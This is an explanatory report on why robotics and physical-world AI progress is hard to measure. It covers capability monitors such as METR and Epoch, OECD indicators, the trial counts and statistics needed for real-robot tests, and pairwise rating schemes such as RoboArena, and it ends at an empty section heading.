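# Measuring Progress in Robotics and Physical-World AI: Why the Instruments Are Weak and How a Rapid Advance Could Be Detected

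## What monitors of AI progress can and cannot see in robotics

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. For most of its history, engineers programmed robots' movements by hand. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, follows one path thousands of times, and staff make sure that every part lies exactly where that path requires. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-written motion with neural networks trained on examples. Recently they have begun to build those networks on the same kind of large pretrained models used in chatbots. They aim to build a general-purpose robot that can do many jobs in places not prepared for it.

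Monitors, the organisations and government bodies that track AI capabilities to warn of important changes, try to judge how near that aim is and how quickly robots are approaching it. They have many repeated measurements of AI in language, mathematics and code, but only a few, irregular measurements of physical skill.

### How a learned robot works

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a kitchen cupboard. It usually has a few cameras, often including one on its wrist, and sensors that measure the angle of each joint. The robot policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that takes in the latest images and joint angles several times a second and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. Researchers call a policy a vision-language-action model if it is built from a pretrained vision and language model and takes a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the cupboard", along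 with the images.

Roboticists call the particular body that carries out the commands (its arms, hands, cameras, motors and control interface) the embodiment. A two-fingered gripper has to pinch the cup by its rim, while a five-fingered hand can take the handle, so commands that suit one are useless to the other.

Most such policies learn from demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while a computer records images and motions. Training then adjusts the network until its output resembles what the person did in the same situation. This method is weak in situations that no demonstration covered. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image looks slightly unfamiliar, the next command is a little worse, and the error grows. A good policy corrects such errors and recovers from a half-failed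 grasp.

Manipulation is the handling of objects, such as picking up a cup and setting it on a shelf, as opposed to driving the robot's base across the kitchen. A trial is one attempt, from a set starting position to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task under a stated criterion, and the choice of criterion determines whether, for example, a cup lying on its side counts. Transfer means success on objects, places or tasks absent from the training data, such as a wine glass or the same cup in an unfamiliar kitchen. An intervention is a human stepping in to rescue, correct or reset the robot, for example by freeing a gripper caught on a cupboard door. A person can also replace the policy entirely by teleoperating the robot, in which case the result reflects that person's skill.

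### What a capability instrument must provide

If one laboratory reports a 60% success rate on the cup task in March and another reports 85% in September, robots may have improved. But the second laboratory may also have used a wider cupboard, a more lenient success criterion, or a better gripper, or it may have published only its best results.

To rule out those explanations, a monitor needs tasks that stay fixed. If testers have to change the tasks, enough systems must take both the old and new versions to put the scores on a common scale. Robots must be scored by the same criterion and from the same starting positions, with some way of allowing for their different bodies. Someone other than the developer has to run or check the test. The test must also be repeated often to shorten the detection delay, which is the time between a real change in capability and the moment a monitor's rule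 reports it. With a yearly test, a change at a random moment goes unreported for at least six months on average, even if the next test picks it up. Developers' own safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when its systems reach given abilities, need the same kind of measurement for any threshold they set.

Image recognition researchers could easily share a fixed set of tasks as a file, and the ImageNet collection, with about 14 million labelled pictures, became a common test for the field. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay by a robotics researcher, argues that a file of recorded robot situations cannot do the same job. Each of the robot's actions changes what it encounters next, so a policy's success rate can be measured only where its actions take effect. That requires either simulation or a real robot, and with a real robot someone has to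 put the objects back after every trial.

### Two instruments for digital skills

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do with software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success as a function of task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third,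 and had mixed results on the rest.

METR comes close to meeting all the requirements above. It is separate from the developers, scores every model on the same suite, and keeps a dated log, in which it recorded fifteen additions of new models between March 2025 and May 2026. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also re-estimated 14 existing models on the new version, which kept the series continuous (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

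The task suite is nonetheless becoming too easy to measure the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Small analytical choices matter more near the suite's upper limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less.

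Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, deals with saturation in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests (benchmarks, in the field's word) into a single scale, so that new tests can take over as old ones fill up. The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows from educational testing, is

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the table of known scores, and the overlaps tie the scale together: two models that never took the same test remain comparable if other models took both. The slope governs how long a test stays useful. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model passes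 from 20% to 80% within about 13 index points. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same climb takes about 35.

The index has grown from 41 benchmarks, in the earlier edition that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes, to 59 benchmarks and 264 models in *Included benchmarks*. The current fit contains both the original and the corrected versions of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so correcting a test need not interrupt the series. Because developers may publish only their flattering scores, Epoch adds results from its own evaluations and from independent leaderboards. Epoch describes the index as its own product, but Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the method and supplied some of the paper's authors.

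An index of this kind can in principle give early warning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, simulated a doubling in the speed of progress and detected it reliably within two to three months. They used synthetic data in which the acceleration began at a single clean breakpoint, and they acknowledge that real accelerations may not begin so cleanly.

### Whether either instrument contains a physical task

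METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which a computer can score automatically, and none of its tasks involves a robot. The thirteen evaluations that Epoch runs itself cover mathematics, science and factual questions, programming, and games or puzzles. Among the outside leaderboards that feed Epoch's index, CadEval, a test of computer-aided design, comes closer to the physical world, but its output is a digital model and no machine has to handle an object. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for robotic manipulation.

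Epoch's rules would make it hard to add a robot to the index. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, and a policy that outputs only arm movements cannot take a mathematics test. Epoch also leaves out tests that produce chess-style ratings instead of a score between 0 and 1, which excludes the head-to-head format that some robotics researchers favour because it needs fewer trials.

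METR has looked at a physical skill once. Its side study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons in several new fields, including driving with Tesla's driver-assistance software. The data came from a website that pools drivers' reports of how far the car goes before a human takes over. METR converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures arrive at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half at t = k ln 2. An average of one hour between takeovers therefore gives a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

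On that measure, the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming doubled every two to six months. The comparison is weak because drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it, and because METR itself thought that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. The estimate is also more than a year old, and driving is a different skill from picking things up. For robot arms, METR collected human completion times and published scores from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but its stated findings include no trend for these tasks.

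The choice of what to benchmark may explain part of the gap. METR cautions that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on, and that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Robot trials are expensive. If METR is right, the fields with good measurements are in part the fields where progress comes easily, and a monitor should not assume that robotics will follow the same trend.

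The gap also looks unlikely to close by itself. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) lists physical industries as worth tracking, "not necessarily robotics", and gives the example of an AI that talks a less-skilled technician through repairing a factory machine. Epoch AI did publish a study of robot capabilities, *Where Autonomy Works*, in February 2026, but a single assessment can't show a rate of change.

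### What exists on the physical side

The most systematic official attempt to measure AI progress in robotics comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI against human ability in nine domains, two of them physical, on a scale from 1 to 5. The OECD placed state-of-the-art systems at level 2 on both the manipulation scale, which the roboticist Elena Messina wrote, and the robotic intelligence scale, which covers the ability to combine perception, movement, planning and social behaviour in pursuit of a goal.

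A level 1 robot moves simple rigid objects between positions someone has taught it. A level 2 robot can pick up a cup anywhere within a certain region but has trouble sliding it into a tight gap. Typical tasks are setting a table at level 3, unloading a dishwasher at level 4, and helping a person dress at level 5. Placing a cup on an empty shelf might therefore fall within level 2, while putting it away among other crockery in an unfamiliar cupboard is a level 4 task.

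These descriptions are clear and refer to recognisable work, which is more than most robot benchmarks offer, but they are poor at detecting change. A policy could raise its success rate on loose objects from 50% to 95% and stay at level 2. The evidence for the ratings is also thin. The OECD's experts could draw on thousands of tests for language, but for manipulation Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels and none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. She also found that few manipulation benchmarks keep a leaderboard over time. The experts reached their robotic intelligence rating by consensus, based on a literature review, workshops and interviews.

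OECD staff released the indicators as a beta version on June 3, 2025, and invited comments from AI researchers and policymakers. The chapter that presents the scales gives no date for the next round of ratings. A later paper by the OECD (2026) maps the indicators onto occupations and finds some jobs more exposed to language systems and others to robotics and machine vision. A coarse scale may be good enough for that purpose, but a monitor needs a finer one to tell whether robots improved between January and June.

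The broadest official survey of AI capabilities is published on a schedule but contains little about robots. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and over 100 experts contributed to it. It covers general-purpose AI, chiefly language, vision and agentic models. Its executive summary lists reasoning about physical space among the things that leading systems still do badly, along with counting the objects in an image. A summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers, describes the limitation slightly more broadly, as difficulty with tasks that involve interacting with the physical world or reasoning about it.

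That weakness is reported without a number. For coding, Bengio and colleagues could write that agents now reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, because coding had been measured repeatedly. Monitors also can't judge how well a robot policy handles a cup from a language model's trouble with spatial questions, since the two are different systems and are tested differently.

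Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The team also issues shorter Key Updates between editions, for the reason given in the title of its Transformer article announcing the first one, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. More frequent reports help only where there are new measurements to summarize.

### Where the shortage lies

Some parts of robotics have regular statistics. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts how many factory robots firms buy each year and where. The count is almost no guide to skill, since a manufacturer can double its number of robot arms while every arm still repeats a fixed path. Driverless-car companies report crashes to regulators, which gives outsiders a record of machines operating among the public.

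General-purpose manipulation has no long-running shared measure. Candidates are appearing, such as RoboArena, which lets researchers test their policies on real robots they do not own. Even a good ranking of policies would not measure the robots' hardware, and It Can Think points out that joint positions, sensor placement and motor heat often matter more to the result than the algorithm. A fair comparison of complete humanoid robots from rival companies would have to resemble an athletic contest, with each robot loading a dishwasher against the clock. It Can Think doubts that the big companies will enter one soon, because they have too much to lose and too little to gain.

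## How many robot trials a result needs, and what they cost

The result of any test on real robots depends partly on luck. The same policy can place a cup on one attempt and knock it over on the next because the cup started two centimetres further left. Testers repeat the trial to average out the luck, but each repeat occupies a robot and usually a person.

### What one trial involves

The Toyota Research Institute, a robotics and AI laboratory that the carmaker funds, has described this work in unusual detail. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025) compared policies for two-armed robots in 1,800 real trials. In one task, the robot cores and slices an apple, wipes the knife and returns it to its sheath.

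Before each trial, an operator arranges the objects until the live camera picture matches an image of the intended starting position overlaid on a screen. Operators still misplace objects, pick up a similar but wrong one, or forget one. Cloth, loose food and crowded scenes cause the most trouble, and the apple task needs a fresh apple for each trial.

The operator then starts the robot and watches. Toyota's operators stopped a run only if the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or got stuck. An attempt at the apple task can last three minutes. The stopping rule has a large effect on the score. In another task, turning a mug the right way up, the best policy succeeded in 88% of real trials, but in 50% when Barreiros and colleagues re-scored the same trials with the shorter time limit from their simulator.

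Each run then has to be judged. Toyota's operators answered a list of yes/no questions, 14 for the apple task. Without such a list, witnesses can disagree about the same run. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of the three authors watching called it a failure, and the third called it a success.

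Finally, someone puts everything back. Equipment also needs attention between trials. Toyota recalibrates its robots' cameras every week, and motors fail. A robot can do some of the resetting itself. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a test station in which a second policy returns the objects to their starting positions. Over 24 hours, people had to step in only three times, and the paper estimates that the system saves more than 99% of human time. Each trial still takes robot time, and the method suits only tasks that a robot can undo, which rules out slicing an apple.

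Five minutes per trial, including setup and reset, is a reasonable working figure. In the apple task, the attempt alone can take three minutes. PhAIL, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves items from one bin to another, allows 30 seconds per item, or four minutes for a typical load of eight, according to *Introducing PhAIL*, the launch post by Positronic Robotics, which runs the benchmark.

### What a given number of trials can show

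If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 30% to about 70%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the interval to between 45% and 55% takes about 380 trials.

Comparing two policies is harder, because both success rates are uncertain. A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, each policy needs roughly

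n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 50% and 60% the formula gives about 385, and a slightly more exact version gives 387. That is some 32 hours of testing for each policy at five minutes per trial. With only 20 trials each, testers would have about a one in ten chance of noticing the difference. They could reliably detect an improvement only if it took the robot from 50% to about 90%.

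| What the tester wants to show | Trials needed | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate near 50%, to within 5 points | 380 | 32 |
| 70% is better than 50% | 93 per policy | 16 for both |
| 60% is better than 50% | 390 per policy | 65 for both |
| 55% is better than 50% | 1,570 per policy | 260 for both |
| Failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 without a failure | 250 |

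The last row matters for robots that will run unattended. If a robot fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in all for the same confidence. Even a robot that fails only once in 3,000 trials on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 3,000-trial test.

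### Trials that share conditions

All these figures assume that trials are independent, meaning that once the policy's overall success rate is known, the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Robot trials are rarely independent. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting positions. The policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If the policies had been tested on different mixes of positions, one could have looked far better than the other.

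Statisticians handle this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the number of trials needed:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, the paper on the bin-picking benchmark, measured this on real data. Each run contains about 4.4 completed placements, and the times they take have a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71, which implies a design effect of about 3. For his own statistical test, which asks only whether each placement beat a given time, he estimated 2.25.

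If a design effect of 2.25 applied to the examples above, the number of trials needed per policy would rise from 390 to about 880. The interval for 10 successes in 20 would widen to roughly 23% to 77%, and 3,000 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 440. The size of the effect will differ between laboratories, but ignoring it makes results look more certain than they are.

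Conditions can also change for a whole batch of trials at once. After a reorganisation of their laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies from four of the same positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before, but now failed all eight. A policy that still succeeded 65% of the time would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so. In the PhAIL tests, one policy moved 58% of items when the outside camera was on the same side as the destination bin and 36% when it was on the opposite side. More trials with the camera in one place would not have revealed this difference.

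The same problem arises with the choice of tasks, and it is more serious for anyone who wants to know how capable a robot is in general. In Toyota's simulated breakfast scenes, policies trained on a single task succeeded 13.5% of the time at placing a kiwi and 68.5% of the time at turning a cup over. If success rates vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a tester picks eight tasks at random, the average is uncertain by about 14 points either way, even if each task is repeated 1,000 times. Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty, but adding repeats soon stops helping. Retesting the same eight tasks every year avoids the uncertainty when measuring change, but the measured change holds only for those tasks.

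### Ten to 25 trials per task

Most robotics research falls far short of these numbers. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on learned robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was most common. None reported confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. Positronic puts the usual number at 10 to 25 per task in its plainer account of the work, *How do you know if you're making progress?*, and considers the results anecdotes rather than measurements.

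The criticism is fair for claims about single tasks but less fair for overall averages. RT-2, a Google policy in the survey, had only about 10 to 15 trials per task but about 6,000 in total. That can be enough for a comparison across all tasks if testers account for clustering.

Positronic's PhAIL gets more information from each trial by recording how long the robot takes to place each item, whereas a success rate is the same whether the robot takes five seconds or 25. PhAIL plots these times as a curve, F(t), the share of items placed within t seconds. If the robot loses an item for good or triggers a safety stop, that item counts as taking forever, so the curve levels off below 100%. If the time limit runs out while the robot is still working, the analysis records only that the item would have taken longer than that. The curve's steepness reflects speed, and its final height reflects reliability.

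Arkhangelskiy tested four policies on the same arm with wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. He trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations. Three were pretrained, and the fourth, ACT, learned from these demonstrations alone. A scheduler chose the policy at random for each run, and the operator did not know which one it had chosen. The table's middle columns come from the paper, and the last column comes from the earlier launch post, which used a smaller dataset.

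| Policy | Seconds per item (95% interval) | Speed relative to a person steering the robot | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the same robot | 10.5 (10.3–10.8) | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 (69.2–87.0) | 13.8% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 77.2 (69.0–86.4) | 13.3% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 100.9 (85.8–117.6) | 10.5% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 (147.0–185.6) | 6.4% | 2.7 |

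The averages count a permanent failure as 240 seconds. The best policies were about seven times slower than a person steering the same arm. People handled 1,331 items per hour with their own hands and 330 when steering the arm, while the best policy handled 64.

A warehouse manager would probably ask for the time between interventions, since a robot that needs help every four minutes saves little labour. But the measure depends on the time limit, because the paper's formula divides the average time per item by the share of items that the robot fails to finish in time. If the launch post used the same formula, a slow robot that needed no rescue would still score badly. The paper's two counts of safety stops also differ, with ACT's rate at 2.0% of runs in one and zero in the other.

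Even which model ranks first depends on the summary statistic. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds, π0.5 came first on speed relative to a person, and ACT had the best chance of beating the person on a given item. ACT was often quick when it succeeded but did worse on the slow cases.

To test whether two policies differ at all, Arkhangelskiy measures the largest vertical gap between their curves for each object and averages it over the four objects. With 25 runs per object, this gap test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT 80% of the time. Tests based on success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% for any of the three closest pairs, even with 30 runs per object. The gap test could not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T, but he predicts that about 45 runs per object would be enough.

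He also claims that the method needs about 30 times fewer trials than a success-rate test, which overstates the difference. He calculates that detecting a five-point difference in success rates takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object, but his own formula gives about 310 to 780. He also compares the trials needed to detect that five-point difference with the trials his method needs to detect gaps of 12 to 18 points between the curves. His detection rates come from resampling the study's own runs, which treats every gap that appeared in them as real. The method does seem to need fewer trials than a success-rate test, but how many fewer is uncertain. It also shows only that two policies differ, so detecting improvement would require a separate measure of which one is better.

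### Getting more from the same robot time

Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose several changes that cost little. Someone other than the evaluator should write a detailed definition of success before testing starts. Evaluators should run all the policies in the same session, in mixed order, without knowing which one is running. They should match starting positions using image overlays or marks on the table. Papers should give the number of trials along with the success percentage, describe the failures, and report how far the robot got through the steps of each task.

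Recording progress through each step can reveal abilities that don't show up in a success rate. One policy for a pancake task succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed at lifting the pancake afterwards. Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray had nearly equal success rates, 13 and 14 out of 20, but they failed in different ways. One policy's failures came mostly from not holding on to the bar, while the other picked it up every time but often put it in the wrong place.

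Matched starting positions can also reduce the number of trials needed, because only scenes where the policies disagree help tell them apart. For the 50% and 60% policies, the tester still needs about 390 scenes if their results on a given scene are unrelated, but about 230 if they share many of the same weaknesses and disagree on only 30% of scenes.

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) calculate a lower bound on a single policy's success rate. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the standard method gives a 95% lower bound of about 72%. That method is slightly too cautious because successes come in whole numbers, so its confidence level can't be exactly 95%. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound. This makes the confidence level exact and puts the bound somewhere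 between 72% and 78%, but two laboratories with identical results can publish different bounds.

They apply the same approach to scores on a continuous scale by bounding the whole distribution, which guards against a policy with a good average but a long tail of bad runs. A widely used formula gives a margin of about 27 percentage points across the whole cumulative distribution for 20 trials, and about 17 points for 50. Their bound is tighter.

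The guarantees require independent trials under unchanging conditions, so Vincent and colleagues advise testers to fix the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions in advance. They warn against continuing to test as daylight fades or until enough good results have come in.

If testers apply an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of trials and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Sequential tests avoid this by setting stricter stopping rules from the start.

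The statistician Abraham Wald devised the classic version in the 1940s. Suppose that a tester knows the old policy succeeds 50% of the time and wants to know whether a new one reaches 60%. The tester keeps a running score, adding 0.18 for each success, which is ln(0.6/0.5), and subtracting 0.22 for each failure. If the score rises above 2.77, the tester declares an improvement, and if it falls below −1.56, the tester stops and keeps the old estimate. The test takes about 95 trials on average if the true rate is 60% and about 66 if it is 50%. A test of fixed length with the same error risks needs about 150. (Both figures are far below 390 because the old policy's success rate is already known and the tester is looking for a change in one direction only.)

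In 2025, Snyder and colleagues proposed sequential testing for comparing two robot policies, and Toyota's researchers adopted the approach. The test takes paired results one at a time until it reaches a decision or uses up all the trials. Testers can save further effort by using early results to choose which comparisons to run next.

### What a careful comparison took

The Toyota study combined most of these practices. Barreiros and colleagues trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering hundreds of tasks, then trained them further on individual tasks to see whether they would beat policies that had learned each task from scratch. They used seven test stations, each with two arms and six cameras, and ran 50 real trials for every combination of task, policy and condition, so 1,800 trials cover 36 combinations.

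Operators tested the policies in bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the same starting scene in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Separate reviewers checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, a total that included earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with individual answers in 6.25%. The researchers aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect, but the actual rates were often well above or below that.

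Even this effort gave clear answers for only some individual tasks. Under normal conditions, the policies with broad training were significantly better on two of the three simpler tasks. They were also significantly better on two of five long tasks, including the apple task among the five, when measured by success rate, and on four when measured by the share of steps completed. The advantage of broad training was clear when the researchers pooled the tasks.

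They adjusted for comparing several policies at once, but not for testing on several tasks. With eight tasks and a 5% false-alarm risk on each, the chance of at least one false difference can be as high as 34%, so the pooled results are more reliable than the result for any single task. Their tests also don't measure how much policies vary between training runs of the same method, and repeating the training and testing often enough to do so would be very expensive.

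Barreiros and colleagues ran most of their trials in simulation. They ran more than 47,000 simulated trials, usually 200 per combination, and relied on simulation alone to study how performance grows with the amount of training data. At five minutes per trial, that many real trials would have taken almost 4,000 hours. Simulated trials can supplement real ones only to the extent that they predict what happens on a real robot.

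The study also shows how expensive it is to correct a mistake. After the real trials, the researchers found a coding error in how they had scaled some of the training data. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the experiments and instead checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated test. The corrected policy differed little from the original under normal conditions but did better when conditions changed.

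Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. They ran 50 trials of each policy on each task. Doing the same for ten policies on eight tasks would take 4,000 trials, or about 330 hours at five minutes per trial, for each new measurement.

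## Ranking robot models by shared trials on real machines

Few laboratories can spare hundreds of hours of robot time for each new measurement. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea who share the work by testing policies on their own robots and pooling the results. The idea comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

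### How a comparison works

Every site uses the same setup, called the DROID platform: a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist, at least one more camera beside the robot, and a movable table. Anyone can train a policy for it using a large public collection of demonstrations recorded on the platform.

When an evaluator requests a comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and sends only their network addresses, so the evaluator does not know which models they are. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction, runs the first policy, puts the objects back as closely as possible, and runs the second. The evaluator then scores each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, records which policy did better, and explains why in a sentence or two. Starting conditions need to match only within a pair, so the next comparison can take place in another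 room with other objects.

Developers run their policies on their own servers, so a company can enter a model without handing it over. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it out, ready to intervene if it endangers the robot. A team earns one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it completes, and some institutions donate comparisons to researchers who have no robot.

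### How well the rankings held up

Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison, for 4,284 attempts in all. The average progress scores from these attempts gave an exhaustive ranking. The rankings from pairwise comparisons matched it more closely than a conventional test did, in which each policy made 44 attempts at a fixed set of 17 tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

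This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the pairwise results came from the same tasks and evaluators as the exhaustive ranking, while the conventional test used its own tasks. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a sample of varied tasks predicts performance on that whole variety better than 17 standard tasks do. The check also covered only seven policies, and one of them, PG-Bin, was far worse than the others. *AnyRank* (2026) reanalyses RoboArena's published data and finds that twenty separate trials per policy correlated well with the real results as long as PG-Bin was included, but gave little guidance on how to order the remaining policies.

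Some of RoboArena's creators, including Pertsch, also developed π0-FAST, the strongest policy in the first pool. The blind protocol makes it hard for them to favour it during a trial, and they included every public general-purpose policy that worked on the platform. A monitor would still want outside laboratories to run most of the comparisons.

The evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores in 11% of comparisons. For example, two robots might both nearly close a drawer, but one goes straight to it while the other stops to handle some plastic food. Preferences therefore also reflect speed and manner, which makes it harder to say exactly what a rating measures.

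### From wins to ratings

The usual way to turn wins and losses into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a rating θ and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

Equal ratings give each policy a 50% chance. The difference in ratings is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other.

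Suppose policy A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, B beats C in 20 of 30, and A and C are never compared. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so its rating is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so its rating is ln 2, or 0.69, above C's. A's rating is therefore 1.79 above C's, which means odds of 6 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time.

Real results rarely fit together this neatly. If A then met C and won only 21 of 35 comparisons, no set of ratings could match all three results. The best fit would predict that A beats B 66% of the time instead of the observed 75%, and that A beats C 70% of the time instead of 60%. This happens when policies have different strengths, for instance if C is good at folding cloth and A is not. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden groups of tasks that differ in difficulty to the model, and let each policy be stronger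 in some groups than in others. On their data, the extended model came closer to the exhaustive ranking than either plain Bradley-Terry or Elo, the chess rating system, which updates both players' ratings after every game.

### Why ratings cannot show absolute progress

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 5 to every rating leaves A 1.79 above C and every prediction unchanged. Wins and losses therefore can't determine the overall level of the ratings, so whoever fits the model has to choose it. Atreya and colleagues set the average rating to zero.

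The table shows the effect of that choice when a fourth policy, D, joins the example and beats A three times out of four.

| Policy | Before D joins, average set to 0 | After D joins, average set to 0 | After D joins, C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| B | −0.14 | −0.65 | 0.69 |
| C | −0.83 | −1.34 | 0 |
| D | – | 1.55 | 2.89 |

A's rating falls by half even though A has not changed. Conversely, if all four policies improved by the same amount, every rating in the table would stay the same.

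A monitor can partly fix this by keeping one unchanged policy in the pool as a reference. In the last column, C is the reference and its rating is fixed at 0. Each of the other ratings then measures how much better a policy is than C, and a policy that enters next year can be placed on the same scale.

A reference policy stops being useful for ranking once new policies beat it nearly every time. Distinguishing a policy that beats it 99% of the time from one that beats it 99.5% of the time would take about 4,700 comparisons for each policy. The monitor has to introduce a stronger reference before wins become that frequent and run it alongside the old one for a while to link their results, though each link adds some error.

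Even a perfect reference does not show how good the robots are. Suppose that evaluators always prefer the robot that finishes the task, and that the analysis drops comparisons in which both finish or both fail. A's odds of beating C then equal A's odds of success divided by C's. Odds of about 6 to 1 could mean that C succeeds 1% of the time and A 6%, or that C succeeds 90% of the time and A 98%. A would have no practical use in the first case but might in the second.

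Testers can settle the matter by measuring an absolute success rate. If C completes 20% of a fixed set of tasks, its odds of success are 1 to 4. A's odds are six times as high, so it would succeed 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, B would succeed 33% of the time and D 82%. These conversions are rough because tasks differ in difficulty and evaluators also care about speed, so measuring several policies directly would be safer. RoboArena's progress scores could serve a similar purpose, but evaluators choose their own tasks and may pick harder ones as robots improve. If policy C, unchanged, averaged 40 points in January and 30 in July, that would suggest harder tasks or worn equipment.

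### Unfinished evaluations

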